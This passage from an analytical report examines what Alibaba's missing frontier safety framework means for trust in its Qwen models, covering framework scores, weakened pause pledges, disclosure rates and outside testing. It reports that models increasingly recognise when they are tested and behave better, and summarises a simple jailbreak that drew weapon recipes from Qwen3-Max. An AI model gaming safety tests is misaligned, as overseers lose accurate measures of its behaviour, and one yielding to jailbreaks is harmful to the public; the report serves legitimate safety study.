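DeepSeek is the most informative case because nearly all of the explanations apply to it too, yet it published a framework. But it is only one case, and it differs from Alibaba in ways that could matter. DeepSeek mainly develops models, while Alibaba also runs shops, maps and a cloud business, and is suing the Pentagon. A large company has more departments that can object to a public promise and more business to lose if the promise goes wrong. Tencent, the developer in the table most like Alibaba in size and range of business,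 is not known to have a framework either. Size cannot fully explain the difference, though, because Moonshot and Z.ai are much smaller and had not published one, while Amazon, Google and Microsoft had.

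## What the missing framework means for trust in Qwen

Whatever Alibaba's motives, a company deciding whether to build on Qwen, or a government deciding whether to restrict it, needs to know what it could have learned from a framework and whether it can learn that another way. Some observers think a framework would have revealed very little, because published frameworks are vague and companies rewrite them when they become inconvenient. Others think even a vague promise helps, because outsiders can compare it with what the company does.

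### How weakly published frameworks bind

SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how AI companies manage risk, scored twelve published frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. It used 65 weighted criteria in four dimensions, based on practices from industries that have managed serious dangers for decades, such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Dimension | What a good framework would contain | Median score | Peer ceiling |
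|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | A way to find risks, including ones nobody has listed yet, and an account of how each leads to harm | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | The most risk the company will accept, with measurable thresholds for danger and for safeguards | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Safeguards named in advance, and checks that they keep working | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, who checks the decision, and what the public learns | 20% | 75% |

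Anthropic scored highest of the twelve companies with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. An imaginary company that copied the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion would score 54%, which is called the peer ceiling. A developer with the median score could therefore triple it by adopting commitments its peers have already made.

All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. They tend to use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most also write that they "may consider" a serious step such as pausing development, or will take it "as appropriate". Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors. SaferAI concludes that the frameworks may be more useful to companies for improving their own practice than to outsiders for holding them to account.

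These scores would look better against a gentler standard, since AI is a much younger industry than nuclear power. SaferAI also scored what companies had written, and a company may do more than it wrote, or less. Still, Cohere's framework scored only eight points, so by this measure Alibaba's customers are not necessarily missing a great deal without one.

According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also softened or dropped their pledges to pause, and some of them made a pause depend on what competitors do. Reviewers on the institute's panel called this a "moving goalpost" and argued that it had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". xAI has thresholds, but the reviewers found no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision.

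Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy shows how much a single condition can matter. Under version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, the company no longer promises to pause when its safeguards are inadequate if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. Semafor reported the change that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Suppose a new model crosses a threshold for biological weapons, the safeguards need two more months of work, and a competitor is one month behind. Anyone who had read Anthropic's old policy could have predicted a pause. Under the new one, a pause depends on whether Anthropic thinks one month is a significant lead. The new version relies heavily on safety roadmaps and risk reports, which can inform outsiders but don't require Anthropic to delay a model.

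### What outsiders can do with a weak promise

Outsiders can use a company's published promise to predict how the company will behave, notice when it breaks the promise, and complain. The evidence from 2026 that this works is mixed.

OpenAI's framework correctly predicted its conduct in the case of GPT-6 Astra, because the company restricted work on an unreleased model much as it had said it would at its Critical threshold. Anthropic's handling of Mythos is harder to interpret. The model found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in almost every major operating system and browser, and Anthropic let only selected organisations use it. The Future of Life Institute describes this as a case of models crossing thresholds that companies "themselves judged too consequential" to release without strong restrictions. A company can make that judgement without a written threshold, so the case is only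 weak evidence for the value of frameworks.

A published safety framework may not warn customers that a model could be suspended. Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor to Mythos with more safeguards, to the public in June, presumably because it considered the safeguards sufficient. Within days the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend the model, citing national security. A customer who had studied Anthropic's framework would have had no warning, because the government made the decision using its export-control powers.

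Even the weakened pledges are evidence that published frameworks are useful. Critics could object to Anthropic's revision because they could compare both versions, and the Future of Life Institute could ask the company to reverse it. If Alibaba had an internal rule about pausing and dropped it that same week, nobody outside the company would know. SaferAI similarly argues that when a company states how much risk it will accept, outsiders can use that statement to notice when its standards slip.

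Complaints have achieved less, and Anthropic is not known to have restored its pledge. California's SB 53 adds some legal pressure because the state can fine a large developer for violating its own framework, but lawyers do not yet know what counts as a violation. The law may also encourage companies to write vague frameworks, since it is hard to prove that a company broke a promise to act "as appropriate."

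A framework of the usual quality would not bind Alibaba much, so its existence alone would not be a reason to trust Qwen. But a framework could help outsiders without meeting all 65 of SaferAI's criteria. Even one page would be useful if it stated which test result would stop a release, who would make that decision, and whether testers examine a model with its safeguards switched off. DeepSeek's December policy covers all three points in some form, so readers can check DeepSeek's next release against it.

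### Published test results for Chinese models

Alibaba could partly make up for the missing framework by publishing safety test results with each model. A review by SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, suggests that Chinese developers rarely do this. It covered 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies, including Alibaba, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The firm found safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%. Nine models, or 1.1%, had results published by launch, The Indian Express reported in October.

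The researchers listed 741 product models and 116 research models, recorded when each one appeared and whether its weights were available, and then searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports. *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), from the Arabic-language news site Arab48, explains that they counted a disclosure only if the developer gave a number or a substantive conclusion about a particular model, on a subject such as harmful answers, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. A general claim that the company had trained or evaluated the model for safety did not count, and a test of one model in a family did not count for the other sizes.

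SecurityLab, a Russian security news site, reports in *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (2026) that developers of another 16 models published results only after launch, with a median delay of 42 days and a maximum of 349. The timing for the remaining six was presumably unclear. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 releases, and the other 13 presumably came with statements too general to count.

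The published results often covered less severe risks. Only three of the nine launch documents reported tests of cyberattack or biological capabilities, and the one for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came closest to a proper assessment of those capabilities. As of September, no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests that covered cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks.

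News accounts of the review do not give a separate figure for Alibaba. SemiAnalysis warned against ranking companies by their percentages, because companies name and count model versions differently. A company that releases a model in eight sizes and publishes tests for only the largest scores 12.5%, while a company that publishes the same tests for its only model scores 100%. Alibaba offers Qwen in many sizes, so this method would probably make it look worse than a competitor with equally good tests of its flagship.

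The review also gave no comparable figure for American developers, so it cannot show how far Chinese companies lag behind them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish safety reports for some of their major launches. If every small and experimental American model were counted, the percentage would probably also be low, though perhaps not as low as 3.6%.

### How much to read into silence

Baptista stresses in *Selon un rapport, les développeurs chinois d'IA*, the French version of a Reuters report on the review, that the review measures what companies disclosed, not whether they tested their models. DeepSeek, for example, reportedly evaluated its models for frontier risks in 2025 without announcing it. Chow reported those tests in the South China Morning Post, citing a person familiar with the matter.

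Some simple arithmetic shows how little the silence proves. Suppose developers had thoroughly tested half of the 857 releases, and published results only for models in that half. The 31 releases with results would then be about 7% of the tested ones. If someone picked a release at random from those without results, the chance that its developer had tested it would be:

(428.5 − 31) / (857 − 31) ≈ 48%

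Suppose there is a 50% chance that a release was thoroughly tested. If developers rarely publish their test results, finding none would hardly change that estimate. If they publish results for nine in ten of the releases they test, finding none would lower it to about 9%. The 50% is invented, but whatever the starting figure, missing results are stronger evidence that a company didn't test thoroughly when others in its position usually publish.

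Alibaba's silence may soon count against it more than it did in September. Since then, Moonshot has published scores from its cyber tests, Tencent has promised to release a safety report with the weights of Hy4, and DeepSeek has commissioned an outside review. If such disclosures become normal for Chinese flagship models, people will be more likely to suspect that a company that publishes nothing has no good results to report.

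Alibaba said that experts had found no sign of large-scale cyber risk from Qwen4-Max, which came out after the period that SemiAnalysis reviewed. This statement concerns a particular model and a dangerous capability, so it might just qualify as a substantive conclusion under SemiAnalysis's definition. If so, the definition is generous, because readers still can't tell from the statement what the experts did.

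### Testing Qwen without Alibaba's help

Outsiders can test what an open-weight Qwen model can do without relying on Alibaba's word. Anyone with suitable hardware can download the model, run it without Alibaba's filters, retrain it to remove its refusals, and test how well it performs a dangerous task. A determined criminal would use it under the same conditions. A second laboratory can repeat the test on an identical copy, and Alibaba cannot block the work or edit the findings. Such tests are a better measure of what a model can do than a system card, which readers mostly have to take on trust.

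But outsiders can start testing a model only after Alibaba has released the weights. If they needed six weeks to discover that the model was useful for making a pathogen, people would already have been downloading it for six weeks. Outside tests can therefore show that a release was a mistake, and perhaps make the company more careful next time, but they can't prevent that release.

Closed models such as Qwen4-Max are harder to test. Outsiders can reach them only through Alibaba's service, so they test the model and its filters together and cannot easily tell which one stopped a dangerous answer. Alibaba can change either one the day after a test. It can also suspend the accounts of people who break its rules, and a researcher asking how to make a nerve agent may look exactly like someone who wants to make one. The American company OpenAI did this to the China Media Project, a research group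 that studies Chinese media, after the group tried just one of the prompts it was using to test chatbots.

The same group had more success with Alibaba. In late 2025 it asked the chatbot version of Qwen3-Max how to make fentanyl, anthrax, cyanide, napalm and several explosives and weapons, and the chatbot gave detailed recipes for all of them. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*, the group's account of the test, describes the jailbreak as a simple one that people had used on ChatGPT three years earlier. The group needed about five minutes to jailbreak the chatbots it tested, whereas Britain's AI Security Institute had reported that some models took up to seven hours.

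This is good evidence that Qwen3-Max refused dangerous requests poorly. It is much weaker evidence that the model was dangerous, because the group did not test whether a novice could follow the recipes, or do more with them than with a library. The evidence also concerns a model from 2025. Alibaba says it trained Qwen4-Max with additional safety data to address CBRN risks, which may have fixed the problem. Nobody is publicly known to have repeated the test on the new model, although anyone with an account could try, at some risk to the account.

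Holistic AI, a company that sells tools for AI oversight, tested two smaller Qwen models for resistance to jailbreaks. According to TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge*, Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct resisted 84% of the attempts, while QwQ-32B, an older reasoning model, resisted only 32%. The best models in the test, one from Anthropic and one from MiniMax, resisted all of them. Although both Qwen models have about 32 billion parameters, QwQ-32B failed roughly four times as often. SemiAnalysis was therefore right not to assume that a result for one model applies to others in the same family, and customers should not assume it either.

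Other testers follow many models over time. Concordia AI (2026) publishes quarterly results from a risk-monitoring platform. Its report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Concordia AI staff also contributed to a study of more than 20 models across seven risk domains, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*. There are now more Chinese researchers to do such work. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* reports that Chinese output of AI safety papers rose from a couple a month in 2023 to between 50 and 60 by mid-2026.

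These testers face a growing problem, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave better as a result. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported a research laboratory's finding that Chinese models had gone from almost no test awareness to nearly the American level within months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, noted in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. Alibaba's internal tests are equally affected. With an open model, researchers can at least check its internal computations for signs that it has recognised a test.

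| What an outsider might want to know | Smaller open-weight Qwen models | Qwen4-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Does it refuse dangerous requests? | Yes, after release | Partly, through Alibaba's service |
| What can it do without safeguards? | Yes, after release | No |
| Will it behave the same way next month? | Yes, for a saved copy | No, unless Alibaba guarantees a fixed version |
| What did Alibaba find before release? | Only what Alibaba discloses | Only a brief conclusion |
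| What result would have stopped the release? | No | No |
| What can the models Alibaba uses internally do? | No | No |

*"Yes" means that an outsider can find out.*

Outside testing works best for questions about a model and is a poor way to learn how its developer would act. A laboratory could test every open Qwen model perfectly and still not know what Alibaba would do if its next model turned out to be dangerous.

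### Companies that want to use Qwen

Frontier safety frameworks mainly concern dangers such as biological weapons. Most companies that build on Qwen have more immediate worries, such as a customer talking their chatbot into giving illegal advice or an agent deleting files it was supposed to sort. The lack of a framework is therefore a poor reason for an online shop to reject Qwen in favor of a competitor that has one.

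Such a company can learn more by testing the exact model it plans to use, in its own languages and with its own filters. The number of attempts matters. If testers make n independent attempts to misuse a system and none succeeds, they can be about 95% confident that the true success rate for attempts of that kind is below:

3 / n

After 30 failed attempts, the success rate could still be as high as 10%. After 3,000, it is probably below 0.1%. These estimates do not cover types of attack that the testers never tried. Alibaba is not known to have said how many attempts its testers made on Qwen4-Max.

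A company that runs an open Qwen model can keep the version it tested, but it has to supply its own filters and monitoring. A company that uses the closed Qwen4-Max gets Alibaba's safeguards but depends on Alibaba to keep the model available and tell customers about changes.

A framework would give customers some idea of when Alibaba might restrict or withdraw a model. It could not protect them from every interruption, as Anthropic's customers found when the US government suspended Fable 5. A bank or hospital that would suffer from a sudden withdrawal needs a second supplier whether or not the first has a framework.

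Large customers can also ask Alibaba to share unpublished information under a confidentiality agreement, including the test results for Qwen4-Max, the rule for withholding a model, and the name of the person or committee that applies it. A refusal would be informative because Alibaba would be turning down a paying customer who had promised to keep the answer secret.

### Regulators

The lack of a published framework matters least to a regulator that can demand documents, as the European Commission can if Qwen4-Max falls under the AI Act. Alibaba may have done the work without publishing it, so the regulator should treat the SemiAnalysis figure as a reason to ask for documents, not as proof that the company has neglected its duties.

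A regulator that only required a framework might receive one like the median document SaferAI scored, which uses words such as "severe" instead of numbers and does not make clear who decides. It would learn more by asking Alibaba for the details missing from its launch statement, including what result would have stopped the release, and for test results with filters switched off and refusals removed.

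The most urgent question is whether the internal review covered the smaller open-weight models from the same series. A regulator can order Alibaba to restrict Qwen4-Max after a bad finding, but it can do little about weights that people have already downloaded. Inspecting open models is therefore most useful before release, when a regulator still needs Alibaba's cooperation.

Governments without such powers can test open models themselves, as Britain's AI Security Institute has done with Kimi K3. They can also follow outside testing in China. CAICT, the government-affiliated institute that reported on attack code from Chinese models in 2025, has begun its 2026 assessments and is inviting companies to register, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. If Alibaba registered Qwen4-Max and the institute published the results, outsiders would have a check that did not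 come from the company. But a company that expects a bad result can choose not to register, so the list of participants may be as informative as their scores.

### Rival laboratories and governments

The missing framework matters most to those who want developers in several countries to slow down together. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and the chief executive of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that each proposal depended on well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time under the same verifiable terms. None of the proposals defined what would trigger a pause or who would decide when to end it.

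If Anthropic will pause only when it has a significant lead under its revised policy, its decision depends on what it expects competitors to do. Alibaba has never described any circumstances in which it would stop, so a cautious competitor has to assume that it would continue. Given the weakened American pledges, Alibaba has good reason to assume the same about Anthropic. Both companies could therefore continue even if each would prefer that both stop.

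Published thresholds would help a little in negotiating a pause, because negotiators could start from limits that both sides had already described. But companies can revise their own frameworks, as Anthropic did, so a rival would also need a way to check what Alibaba was training. Open weights don't provide that check, because they show only what Alibaba could build some months earlier and chose to release, while a pause would mainly concern models that were unfinished or in internal use.

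Outsiders have little idea what a Chinese company would do with a model as capable as Mythos. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* offers three guesses: the developer releases it with minimal intervention; ministries and trusted companies get it first, and consumers get a limited form later; or it stays inside laboratories and ministries, and outsiders hear only rumours. Foreign laboratories could test the model in the first case, but only after its release, and in the third they would have no model to test. Alibaba might say in a framework which of these it intended, although the government could overrule it.

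*Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* argues that disclosure would also help Beijing. It says American leaders are unlikely to take Chinese statements about safety seriously while all of China's frontier companies have worse safety and transparency practices than xAI, and that a binding Chinese law at least as strong as SB 53 would be more convincing. The comparison with xAI now looks too harsh, since Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai both finished above it in the Future of Life Institute's overall ranking for 2026. The broader argument still holds, because xAI received a failing grade and ranking above it will not persuade many sceptics in Washington.

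Trust in Alibaba would matter less if American companies could slow down without losing their lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow closely after American ones. They learn from American models, copy proven methods, and save computing power by avoiding failed experiments. If American laboratories held new models back for an extra six months, Chinese laboratories would have to wait longer to learn from them, so the gap might hardly change. If so, the United States could regulate its own companies without an agreement. But the estimate is uncertain, and if the United States slowed down alone, it would still want to know how dangerous the Chinese models behind it were becoming.

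Rival laboratories can find out part of this by testing Qwen's open models themselves. Anthropic's red team, which attacks models to find their weaknesses, has tested Z.ai's GLM-5.3 (Willison, 2026). But a rival has a commercial interest in showing that a competitor is unsafe, so Alibaba would have reason to dispute a bad result.

An outside tester that both sides accepted would be more useful. DeepSeek paid for Concordia AI's review of DeepSeek V4 Pro but could not change the findings. Alibaba could have its next flagship model reviewed on the same terms before launch, with the filters off, and publish the result.

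Washington may have something to offer in return. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* cites several people at the World AI Conference in July who said that American limits on computing power leave Chinese laboratories with fewer resources for testing. The gesture of goodwill they requested most often was the removal of Chinese companies from American restriction lists. Alibaba is suing to get off the Pentagon's list, so it would probably welcome such an offer, although a safety review could not settle the Pentagon's allegation of military ties.
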